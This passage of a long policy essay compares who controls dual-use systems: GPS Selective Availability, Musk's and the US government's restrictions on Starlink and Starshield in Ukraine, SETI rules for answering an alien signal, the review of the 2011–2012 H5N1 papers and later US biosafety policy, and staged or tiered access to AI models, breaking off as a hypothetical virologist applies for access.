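The corrections must be recent. If the clock error changes by half a metre per second, a correction that is ten seconds old is off by five metres.

The US Coast Guard, then part of the Department of Transportation, built a chain of such stations and broadcast the corrections for free. The government was therefore paying one department to add an error to the signal and another to remove it. According to *GPS Accuracy*, a US government page, civilians using aids of this kind can get better accuracy than the military does. An enemy within range could also use the corrections, so the error had little military value near an American coast.

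### A joint board, and who decides in a war

In March 1996 President Clinton issued a directive that put GPS policy under an Interagency GPS Executive Board. He said he intended to end Selective Availability within ten years, once the armed forces had prepared to do without it, and that from 2000 the President would review its use every year. The Departments of Defense and Transportation chaired the board as equals, but the Department of Defense still bought and ran the satellites.

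Clinton ended the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals at the first opportunity. It stopped on all the satellites at once, a few minutes after midnight Eastern time on 2 May 2000, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001). In *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, the government said it expected civilian accuracy to improve from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that a receiver in Colorado had a circular (horizontal) error of 2.8 metres in the first few hours, or 4.6 metres with height included. These measurements probably aren't comparable with the government's figures, which are limits for nearly all readings. A circular error is normally the radius that contains half the readings, and this one came from a single receiver on a single night.

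In 2004 a committee of deputy secretaries, chaired by the same two departments, replaced the board. In 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the ability to add the error. According to *Selective Availability*, the government's page on the subject, this made the decision of 2000 permanent. Even if a later President reversed that decision, adding the hardware to satellites in orbit would be difficult.

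The Pentagon kept the power to deny GPS to an enemy, but focused on blocking the civilian signal one region at a time, so that a war in one place need not reduce accuracy elsewhere. A 1997 law, section 2281 of title 10 of the US Code, requires the Secretary of Defense to provide the civilian service continuously and worldwide, without charging users directly. It also forbids the Secretary to accept a restriction proposed by a civilian regulator if it would harm the system's military potential. In wartime the President, acting through the Secretary of Defense, therefore has the final say. The board could advise, but there is no appeal for a hospital or a geologist in a region where the military jams the signal.

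The arrangement still worked well in peacetime, and some people want a similar joint board for AI. The civilian departments won without outvoting the Pentagon, because they had a written date for reviewing the restriction on GPS accuracy, and by that date differential correction had made the restriction nearly pointless.

### Crimea and Kherson

Starlink users connect through a small dish, or terminal. SpaceX uses software to control which terminals work, where they work and how fast they may move. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, switched the service on over Ukraine in February 2022, after Russia invaded and the Ukrainian government asked for help. Ukraine has since received more than 50,000 terminals, according to Euronews' Russian-language report *SpaceX и Минобороны Украины блокируют доступ России к Starlink* (2026).

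The best-known dispute of that year concerned a Ukrainian attack by unmanned boats on the Russian fleet in Crimea. The Ukrainians thought Starlink coverage was on near the Crimean coast, but it never had been. They asked Musk to extend it for the attack, and he refused. In September 2023 an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk wrongly described him secretly ordering engineers to turn coverage off to stop the attack, which Isaacson corrected within days. Musk later said that American sanctions on Crimea prevented him from providing service there without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the President.

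The correction made Musk look better until July 2025, when Reuters reported that he had cut off coverage elsewhere in September 2022. Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* carries the story. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later took the town.

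SpaceX called the report inaccurate without naming an error. The sources are anonymous, but people inside the company and at the front independently described the same blackout, which makes the account fairly convincing. The evidence for the motive is weaker. The three insiders believed Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, but nobody has produced a record of his reasons.

### A military version of the same satellites

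The Pentagon responded to this dependence by becoming SpaceX's customer. In June 2023 it confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. That September the Space Force awarded a contract for Starshield, SpaceX's version for governments, according to Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026). Agencies order Starshield through a Space Force office. The US government has also bought its own satellites from SpaceX, including a spy constellation.

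Ukraine's forces got access to Starshield in December 2024. Washington agreed because the arrangement gave the Pentagon more control over how Ukraine used the service, according to Digi24's *Kievul insistă pentru reînnoirea contractului pentru Starshield* (2026). Ukraine's contract with the US government ends in the middle of 2027, according to a Ukrainian diplomat cited in The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives the end date as April and says Germany pays.

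Heavy government buying does not confirm that Washington has full operational authority, although Primary Ignition concludes that it does. Ukraine's Starshield service uses the same satellites and receivers as an ordinary household subscription, according to *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, an Economist article published in Hindustan Times. The Pentagon formally controls the service, but SpaceX operates it, so SpaceX's engineers are the ones who can change the settings.

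### The whitelist

By late 2023 Russian troops were using Starlink too, on terminals that SpaceX says it never sold to Russia. In December 2025 they began using it to guide drones on a large scale. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that a month later one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours. Jamming hardly affects such a drone, and an operator hundreds of kilometres away can steer it by live video.

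Since 2 February 2026, a Starlink terminal has worked in Ukraine only if it is on a whitelist. The Ukrainian government compiles the list and SpaceX blocks all other terminals. Civilians register at a public service centre with a passport and a tax card, businesses apply online, and the armed forces use their own secure system. Ordinary terminals also lose their connection if they move too fast. The ministry's instructions in *Starlink registration* (2026) allow only stationary use and low speeds. SpaceX made terminals restart after two minutes above 90 kilometres per hour, a speed that an ambulance can exceed on a main road.

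Within days Ukraine's defence minister announced that the Russian terminals had stopped working. One of his advisers, who had strong reason to exaggerate, said that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many places. He also admitted that some Ukrainian units had lost service because they had not submitted the details of privately bought terminals in time, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* (2026). The authorities later found that a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. Khimich argues that no service sold openly to civilians can reliably keep out an enemy's army. That seems right, although a thousand terminals is a much smaller problem than unrestricted use.

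Ukraine's own fast drones needed an exemption from the speed limit, which they got through special Starshield military accounts. Ukraine had wanted the limit, but it made the country's best drones depend on a setting that others could change.

### The speed limit nobody ordered

On the night of 13 October 2026 that exemption failed. Drones on Starshield lost their connection above about 160 kilometres per hour, and some units reported trouble at half that speed. Full-speed service resumed on 24 October, but the limit returned in November. By the end of the month it applied only over Russian-occupied territory (TechRadar, *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit*, 2026). Soldiers with stationary terminals hardly noticed the limit, but it affected strike drones that fly 50 to 200 kilometres to attack Russian supply lines, many at twice the permitted speed, and interceptors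 that chase jet-powered drones. The Economist suspects that Ukraine exaggerates the harm to its interceptors but considers the harm real.

At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Ukraine's forces can't use the service inside Russia, so the speed limit could not have stopped those attacks directly and could only have worked as a threat.

Everyone with any authority over SpaceX's satellite service has said that someone else restricted Ukraine's access. The Straits Times published Reuters' account as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* supports an earlier Wall Street Journal story.

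| Account | Who made the decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | The US military and ultimately the President | His own posts |
| SpaceX | Nobody, because there was a technical fault | What it told Ukraine's defence ministry |
| Hegseth, for the Pentagon | Starlink, under its terms of service | Remarks to reporters |
| Marco Rubio, Secretary of State | Musk, under a private contract | Public remarks |
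| Reuters | Someone in the White House | Two American officials and one Western official, unnamed |
| Wall Street Journal and CBS News | Musk, after talking to officials | Unnamed officials and others familiar with the matter |
| The Economist | Not the Pentagon, which the decision bypassed | An unnamed source in the US government |

A fault is the least likely explanation, because it would have had to recur at the same round figure of 100 miles per hour and then affect only one side of the front. SpaceX runs the network, so its staff almost certainly made the change. It is uncertain whether anyone in the White House asked them to, and Musk may have acted on what he took to be the President's wishes without a formal order. The Economist's source adds that SpaceX partly restored the service only after the Pentagon sent it a notice of non-compliance. If that is true, the Pentagon formally had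 the final say but learned of the decision after it was made.

On 2 December Rubio said that Starshield was under American control but that the contracts were not yet in effect. This is hard to reconcile with nearly two years of Ukrainian use, though he may have meant the next contract. A day earlier a NATO official had said that the alliance still could not tell who was making the decisions, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian-language report *Рубіо*.

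Official oversight has been slow. The Pentagon's inspector general declined a request from senators to investigate, according to UNN's *Ukraine's contract for access to Starshield is nearing its end* (2026), though a Senate committee has told those involved to preserve their documents. Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, has more leverage because he can hold up money. UA.News' *US Congressman Himes may not support SpaceX funding* (2026) reports that he told Musk he may not support funding for systems that depend on SpaceX until he gets answers.

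### Whether the owner may decide

Himes argues that the government buys Starshield as a service under contract, so SpaceX has no right to change the terms alone, even though it uses its commercial satellites to supply the service. Hegseth complained that Anthropic, a supplier, wanted a veto over military operations. That complaint has more force against SpaceX, because a change made overnight can crash drones in flight, and people on the ground may die. Musk, the owner, also sees only part of the war and has interests of his own. According to CBS News, he dislikes his company being seen as profiting from the war. Senator Elizabeth Warren said it would be an "enormous risk" to the United States if he made the decision (Carter, 2026, *Warren warns of 'enormous risk' to US if Musk throttled Starshield*).

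Musk's defenders can argue that a firm that sells internet connections never agreed to steer weapons. He says that commercial Starlink is for civilian or defensive purposes and that nobody may use it for offensive operations, according to the Czech report *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* from ČT24. An owner might reasonably fear that his satellites will become targets or that he will help to start a larger war. In 2022, some senior American officials also feared nuclear escalation.

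This second argument justifies refusing a customer, as Musk did when he declined to extend coverage to Crimea, where the Ukrainians had none. It doesn't justify cutting off troops who were already relying on the service, without warning, as he reportedly did at Kherson. An owner who objects to a use can say so before signing or end the contract with notice, much as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and offered to help it change suppliers. The owner's case is even weaker for Starshield, because SpaceX designed and sold that service for military use.

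Taking the decision away from Musk would not give it to Ukraine. The US government already forbids Ukraine to use Starshield against targets inside Russia, and President Zelensky has said his defence ministry asked for American approval to use Starlink there, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. If the US President had openly ordered the speed limit, the same drones would have crashed, but Ukraine would have known whom to ask for a change and Congress whom to question.

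Ukraine will need years to replace Starlink, whereas the Pentagon needed only months to replace Claude. Ukraine has used an Israeli company's satellites for at least one attack, but that system needs specialist operators. NATO forces are also looking for their own alternatives, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026). The European Union does not expect its own constellation, IRIS², until 2029, about two years after Ukraine's Starshield contract runs out.

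## Who may answer a signal from another civilisation

Nobody runs the channel on which a signal from another star would arrive, whereas SpaceX runs the Starlink satellites and can cut off their users. Astronomers have looked for such signals since 1960 in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) but have confirmed none. They have had rules for handling a discovery since 1989, and they disagree with a retired general about what governments would do if a signal arrived.

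### The rules and their force

The International Academy of Astronautics, a learned society in Paris, wrote the rules. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), somebody who thinks they have found a signal should:

1. Check that an extraterrestrial intelligence is the most plausible explanation before announcing anything.
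2. Tell the other parties to the declaration, so that they can observe the source from other sites, and inform the relevant national authorities.
3. Once the evidence looks credible, tell astronomers worldwide and the UN Secretary-General.
4. Announce a confirmed discovery openly and publish the data that others need to check it.
5. Send no response until "appropriate international consultations have taken place".

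In 1995, the academy's SETI committee drafted a companion text on sending messages, and both documents went to the UN's committee on outer space in 2000. The academy adopted a shorter declaration in 2010, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025).

The current version of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* is dated 1 June 2026. It covers any evidence of alien technology, including laser light and artefacts. Discoverers need not disclose their checks until they have confirmed the find. They should then publish a peer-reviewed report that includes any content in the signal, and keep the data in at least two places. The new text drops the earlier request to inform national authorities, though discoverers should obey the law.

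The rule on replies changed slightly between 1989 and 2026. Under the 1989 wording, someone could reply after consultations even if most countries had objected. The 2026 wording forbids a reply "pending the outcome" of consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies, but leaves open whether the outcome is binding. Both versions leave the procedure to a separate agreement. The 1995 draft was a start on such an agreement, but as of 2026 there is still no procedure.

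None of this is law. The 2026 text has no signatories because its drafters wanted everyone in the field to share responsibility for it. The academy has adopted it. The SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, reproduces it in *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection* (2026), but publishing the text does not commit the institute to following it. The SETI League, an amateur group, formally endorsed the 1989 version in 1997. The drafters invited more than 350 people to comment in August 2025 and received 30 responses, mostly favourable, so support is hard to measure even within the field.

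Governments are almost entirely free to decide how to handle a signal. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 commits them to report their space activities to the UN and the public, but only as far as is "feasible and practicable", and listening from the ground probably does not count as a space activity. In the United States, the 1985 directive on fundamental research would let officials classify a discovery made by a university with federal funding. They would need some other legal power to classify a privately funded discovery, and private donors pay for most of the search for signals.

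### The general and the astronomers

Wisian and Traphagan (2020), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argued that merely detecting a signal could start a conflict, because states might fight for sole access to it. Kenneth Wisian is a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, and John Traphagan is an anthropologist.

*On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian, 2020) assumes for the sake of argument that about a dozen facilities in the world could communicate with another star. The United States and its allies have attacked more sites than that in Iraq. A superpower might therefore think it could destroy everyone else's access and keep its own. It might try if it expected revolutionary technology in return, even if that expectation was wrong.

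Wisian and Traphagan recommended that observatories work with the police, secure their perimeters and protect staff and their families. They suggested learning from nuclear plants, biowarfare laboratories and abortion clinics. Wisian also wanted binding treaties and jointly run observatories whose data no single country could cut off.

In *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022), astronomer Jason Wright, philosopher Chelsea Haramia and NASA lawyer Gabriel Swiney replied that a monopoly on contact would probably be neither possible nor useful. They compare an alien physics lesson to a nuclear weapons textbook given to medieval scholars, who had no industry to build the weapons. A country advanced enough to use the lesson would probably have rivals close behind. And a country with a new weapon would still face other countries' nuclear missiles.

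The last point is the weakest. As Anthropology News observes, nuclear deterrence works only while nobody has a technology that makes a decisive first strike possible. An alien message is unlikely to provide such a technology, but the existence of missiles doesn't rule that out.

Wright and colleagues also think guards could cause the trouble they are meant to prevent. If soldiers appeared at an observatory, foreign governments might conclude that it had found a signal. Guarding every dish would be impractical, because thousands of commercial and scientific dishes could receive a known signal. Strict secrecy might also end the international collaborations that radio astronomy depends on. They recommend publishing data quickly, exchanging staff between countries and explaining to officials why a monopoly is unlikely.

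The warning about suspicion from Wright and his colleagues is more convincing for guards who arrive suddenly than for a fence that has stood for twenty years. Cooper and Donlin (2022) report in *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?* that Wisian says he mostly has ordinary precautions in mind, such as keeping cars away from buildings. But he and Traphagan chose nuclear plants as a model, so Wright had reason to take the comparison seriously. Both sides agree that the scientists may need protection.

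Wisian seems to have answered the reply only in interviews. In VICE's *Scientists Are Gaming Out What Humanity Will Do If Aliens Make Contact*, he said that many of its points were valid but that it contained "straw man" arguments. His complaint has some basis, because Wright and colleagues argue at length against secrecy, while Wisian's own summary had called for data sharing that nobody could interrupt. He also predicted that governments would take over from scientists as soon as a signal arrived, and nothing in the declaration would stop them.

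### What one country could keep to itself

"It crucially depends on how faint the signal is," Wisian told Cooper and Donlin. He and Traphagan had not quantified this, but a rough calculation is possible.

China's FAST, the largest single dish, is 500 metres across and uses about 300 metres of its surface at a time. The Green Bank telescope in West Virginia is 100 metres across, so FAST collects about nine times as much of any signal. For a steady tone, Green Bank can make up the difference by observing longer. Sensitivity grows with the square root of observing time, so Green Bank needs 81 times as long, or just under seven hours to match five minutes at FAST. Haramia made this argument in general terms.

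The argument doesn't work for a message, because each symbol lasts a fixed time. If Green Bank can't distinguish a symbol from noise in that time, listening longer won't help unless the sender repeats the message. A signal could therefore be strong enough for FAST to read but up to nine times too weak for Green Bank.

Wright and colleagues call it "*a priori* unlikely" that a signal would be readable only by large telescopes. This seems too confident. If equally powerful transmitters were scattered evenly through space, FAST could read them three times as far away as Green Bank can, and so in 27 times the volume. Green Bank could then read only one in 27 of the transmitters that FAST can. A civilisation that wanted us to hear it might send a much stronger signal, but nobody knows whether it would.

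Wright and colleagues' better argument is that countries can combine dishes. About a hundred satellite dishes 30 metres across would collect as much signal as China's FAST telescope. They estimate that equipment to receive a known signal would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. That may be too low for a very faint signal, but a large state could still afford the equipment. So China might have a head start of months or years, but not a permanent monopoly.

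The Earth's rotation makes a monopoly harder still, because a telescope can follow a source only while it is above the horizon. The time depends on the telescope's latitude and the source's declination, its angle north or south of the celestial equator. If H is the angle through which the Earth turns between the source's highest point and its setting, then:

cos H = −tan(latitude) × tan(declination)

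The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so the source is up for 2H/15 hours. At Green Bank, about 38 degrees north, H is about 107 degrees for a star at declination 20 degrees north, so the star is up for roughly 14 hours a day and below the horizon for 10. About 11 percent of the sky never sets at Green Bank, another 11 percent never rises, and the rest rises and sets each day. Everywhere except at the poles, more than half the sky is out of sight for at least part of the day. FAST can follow a source for less time than the formula gives because its dish lies in the ground and can't point near the horizon. Even when a source passes overhead, FAST can follow it for only about six hours.

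A country would need stations around the world to receive a long message without gaps. The United States has such stations for its spacecraft in California, Spain and Australia, but two of them are on other countries' land. The 1989 declaration calls for a network of observers partly so that they can monitor a signal continuously.

| What arrives | Who else could get it | Whether one party could keep it |
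|---|---|---|
| Strong, lasting radio signal | Anyone with a suitable dish, the frequency and the position | Only until those details leak |
| Message just strong enough for the largest dish | States able to combine many dishes | Until they do |
| Burst that never repeats | Only someone already recording that part of the sky | Yes, if there is one recording |
| Extremely short laser pulses | Observatories with very fast detectors | Perhaps for a short time |
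| Probe in the Solar System | Whoever reaches it | Yes |

The third row is a difficult case for the astronomers' side. If a single telescope recorded a burst of information that never came again, its owner would have the only copy, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once had the only bomb cores. But the owner couldn't prove that the burst was real, because no other observatory could look for it. A probe would be more dangerous, since states could race to seize it. Wright told Cooper and Donlin that this possibility does worry him.

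Secrecy is also easier if the discoverer isn't an astronomer. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who helped draft the 1989 declaration, thinks an intelligence agency might pick up a signal by accident and stay silent to avoid revealing what its equipment can do. Wright cites two false alarms as evidence that the field works openly. In one, a supposed signal from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, reached the press while scientists were still checking it. The other, in 2022, came from FAST, where American astronomers had access to the data. These cases are good evidence about civilian observatories, but not about what an intelligence agency would do.

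Garrett (2026) raises a more recent objection in *Beyond the Beacon*. He accepts that nobody could monopolise the channel but expects states and companies to race to decode a message and use what they learn. Neither is a party to the declaration, and a company would have no duty to publish. Garrett chairs the committee responsible for the declaration, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its limits. He cites an exercise in which artists and scientists released a simulated alien message to the public. Volunteers extracted the signal within days but took another year to find the picture of amino acids hidden in it. If decoding a real message took that long, one group could get well ahead of the others even though everybody had the same data. Garrett still favours openness, because others can expose a false decoding only if the data are published.

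### Speaking without permission

Receiving a signal doesn't stop anyone else from receiving it, but one sender can act for everybody, and nobody can recall the message. Transmitting takes a powerful transmitter as well as a dish, so fewer organisations can send than listen, but any organisation that can send can do so without the others' help.

An astronomer who publishes a signal's position so that others can check it also tells every owner of a transmitter where to aim, a drawback of openness that Wright and colleagues mostly leave aside. A government could prevent a reply from its own territory by controlling the transmitters there, but the declaration is only a request that people wait.

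The long wait for a reply reduces what a self-appointed spokesman could gain. Light takes about four years to reach the nearest star, so a reply would take at least eight. Most stars SETI searches are at least 200 light-years away, and an exchange with one of them would take 400 years or more. A government could choose the first words, but it could not keep others out of the conversation for that long.

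People have already sent messages without waiting for a signal. In 1974 scientists used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a short description of humanity towards a star cluster thousands of light-years away, mainly to show that they could. Later senders mostly chose nearby stars. The practice, called METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence), is rare and privately funded, and Wright and colleagues found no significant restrictions on it. Under the 2026 declaration, astronomers who find a signal should wait for the United Nations before they reply, but a footnote excludes METI. A private sender who has found no signal may therefore transmit to the same star without waiting.

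Wright and colleagues survey the arguments for transmitting messages to other civilisations. Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio scientist, pointed out that if every civilisation only listened, none would ever hear another. The astronomer Seth Shostak argues that Earth's life and technology are already so easy to detect that a message adds no danger. Douglas Vakoch thinks the benefits outweigh a tiny risk.

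Opponents of transmission range from people who only want care taken over the content to John Gertz, who has called it "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical". Stephen Hawking compared a visit from aliens to Columbus's arrival in America, which went badly for Native Americans. John Billingham and James Benford want a moratorium until there has been an international debate. Others argue that no small group has the right to speak for humanity, an objection that would apply even if the aliens were friendly.

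Shostak's argument weakens the case for sending as well as the case against. If aliens can already detect us easily, we hardly need a message to tell them that we exist. Supporters of sending can answer that a deliberate greeting also tells aliens we want to talk. But then the message does change something, and neither side can be sure whether that change is harmless or harmful. Jacob Haqq-Misra, an astronomer, argues in The Planetary Society's *The policy implications of active SETI* (2023) that nobody can know in advance whether contact would be good or bad. If he is right, historical comparisons such as Hawking's don't settle much, and the stronger objection to METI is that a few people are taking an unknown risk on everybody else's behalf.

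The IAA SETI Committee's 1995 *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* proposes consultations in the UN's outer space committee, open to all interested states, leading to recommendations that reflect a consensus. One determined state could therefore block a recommendation to transmit, though a determined sender could still transmit without one. Governments could address this by licensing powerful transmissions aimed at other stars, much as they already license broadcasters, but so far they have shown little interest. Cooper and Donlin report that Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute tried for years to interest politicians in the subject and failed.

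## Reviewing dual-use research and grading access to AI tools

Nobody can take back a method once other laboratories have read it in a journal. Governments have two main ways of dealing with research that others could misuse. They can review it before publication, as the NSA did with papers on cryptography, or they can use managed access, giving the sensitive part only to people they have checked. When the US government reviewed two influenza papers in 2011, it found that it also needed a system for managed access, and none existed.

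### Two papers on bird flu

The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu that seldom infects people but had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Two virologists had separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both.

The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* points out that Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier each chose a publisher outside the country where he had done the work. Kawaoka worked in Wisconsin and sent his paper to *Nature*, in Britain, while Fouchier worked in Rotterdam and sent his to *Science*, in the United States. No single government therefore had authority over the author, the funder and the publisher of either paper.

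The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) calls the recommendations "non-binding" and says the government was working on secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need.

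The board reversed itself at a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority now thought that nobody could quickly use the revised papers to cause harm. New information from the field also suggested that the findings might help health officials watch for a dangerous strain. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be keeping useful results to itself.

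The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term. They doubted that it would help much with surveillance, which was too poor to catch such a virus before it spread. They had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, so they weren't against publication in general.

Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to NIH that the board had been biased towards finding "how to get out of this difficult situation". Senator Joseph Lieberman read the letter out at a hearing that April, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012). Outsiders can't easily test the charge, because the board relied partly on unpublished data and a classified briefing. But the situation was difficult, because the promised system of secure access still did not exist. Cutting the details would have kept them from everybody,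 including health officials in countries with outbreaks, so in March the board was choosing between full publication and a restriction harsher than the one it had recommended in December.

### The limits of advice

The director of NIH and the health secretary accepted the board's recommendations. The journals' editors then made their own decisions. The board could not order either journal to cut text. It also could not withhold the first results, which Fouchier had announced at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw the paper.

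Its first recommendation also had a side effect that the board probably didn't intend. Export law in both countries treats research more leniently when the author shares it openly. When the two virologists agreed to cut their papers, they were no longer sharing everything, so export controls took effect, according to *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Partial publication was therefore legally more awkward than full publication.

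The Dutch government insisted on making its own decision, whatever the American board advised. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, for which he risked up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine. He eventually applied, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then sued to establish that scientists don't need export licences for their papers. It lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because the centre had received its licence and so had nothing to sue about. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics interviewed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), thought that a scientist who wanted a ruling on the question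 would have to go to court before applying for a licence, which could delay a paper for years.

The European export rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier argued that his was fundamental. At other times he described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. This is mostly excusable, because funders like research to be useful but the rules are stricter when it is. He had also sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity and believed that his experiments complied with it.

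### Moving the review to the grant

By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, several people already know the dangerous result. The biosecurity board wrote that officials should identify such problems early in the research. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the board's acting chairman, Paul Keim, also regretted how little time it had for papers on the 1918 Spanish flu, which it had recommended publishing in full.

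American policy since then has worked mainly through funding, which can influence research in places where advice to an editor can't. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that NIH's terms had required even its foreign grantees to follow NIH policies. The government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, rules for universities in 2014, guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017, and a combined policy in 2024.

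The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous and required a new policy within 120 days, but the new policy took more than 14 months.

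The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as spreading more easily, and could have serious consequences for society. Work that only might do this goes through a review:

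1. The scientist states in writing whether her proposal might fall under the definition.
2. If it might, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan for keeping the work within the rules.
3. The funding agency sends the proposal to a single review body for the whole government, which should answer within 90 days.
4. The review body makes a recommendation, and the agency decides whether to pay.

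The policy gives the scientist no appeal. If she breaks the rules, she and her institution may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy barely covers journals and only recommends that editors consider stricter review for papers on dual-use research. But a scientist's plan may include warning the publisher before she submits, along with other ways of managing information, and the plan becomes a condition of her grant. This is in tension with the 1985 directive on fundamental research, under which the government should either classify such work or leave it unrestricted.

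Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned for tighter rules, welcomes the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he writes that the policy prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He is probably right about federally funded experiments. The policy doesn't ban privately funded work, and according to a footnote, such a ban would require a new law. But universities with federal funding must report privately funded projects of this kind every year.

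Even some supporters of tighter rules think the policy's wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy defines potential danger as an outcome that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood". In 2012 a board of experts reviewing a finished paper split 12 to 6 on how dangerous it was, and predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done is harder. Other experts object that the ban may weaken preparation for outbreaks, as Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports.

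The deadline for setting up the review body was 18 October, and agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until both are in place, so any delay by the officials harms the scientists more than it harms the officials.

### Where defence bodies come in

Military and intelligence agencies advise under the 2026 policy but have no formal veto. The review body must give them a chance to share information, and its members must include experts in biodefence and national security. The Director of National Intelligence helps compile the list of foreign institutions and people with whom Americans may not do federally funded life-science research abroad.

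The rules also apply to the government's own laboratories, including military ones. But a department head can ask for a review within 30 days if the research is critical to national security and its likely benefits exceed its risks. A university can't ask for this itself. Because the review body only makes recommendations, the Pentagon makes the final decision on research it funds, within the general ban.

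### From staged release to graded access

AI developers came to managed access differently. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built and published a model of about the same size.

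Staged release gave people time to prepare, but OpenAI could not take back any version it had published. Shevlane's "structured access" of 2022 addressed this problem by keeping the model on the developer's servers.

That idea now matters for biological AI models, which can predict what a protein does or propose a new one. The 2026 policy prohibits purely computational research only if a listed foreign party takes part, and it sets up a group of officials to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). For now, the detailed proposals come from researchers and charities.

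A policy article in *Science* proposes sorting data about pathogens into risk tiers and restricting the most worrying data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, grades the tools instead. The riskier the tool, the more its host must find out about a user's identity and legitimacy. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia post, compares the two approaches and treats them as complementary. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans stricter checks for users who want riskier capabilities on its own platform.

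Developers of general-purpose models have also begun to grade access. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed sensitive biology questions to an older model, while Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners, some of them in the life sciences. A virologist who hasn't been vetted may therefore get the weaker model for questions in her own field.

### A virologist applies

Suppose this virologist works at a university and wants a restricted model to help her design a flu vaccine. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a scheme with three layers, adapted from the checks that banks use against money laundering. It might work like this for her:

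1. Her university confirms who she is, vouches for her and takes responsibility for having vetted her. She declares the purpose of her research, and the organisation that hosts the model opens an account.
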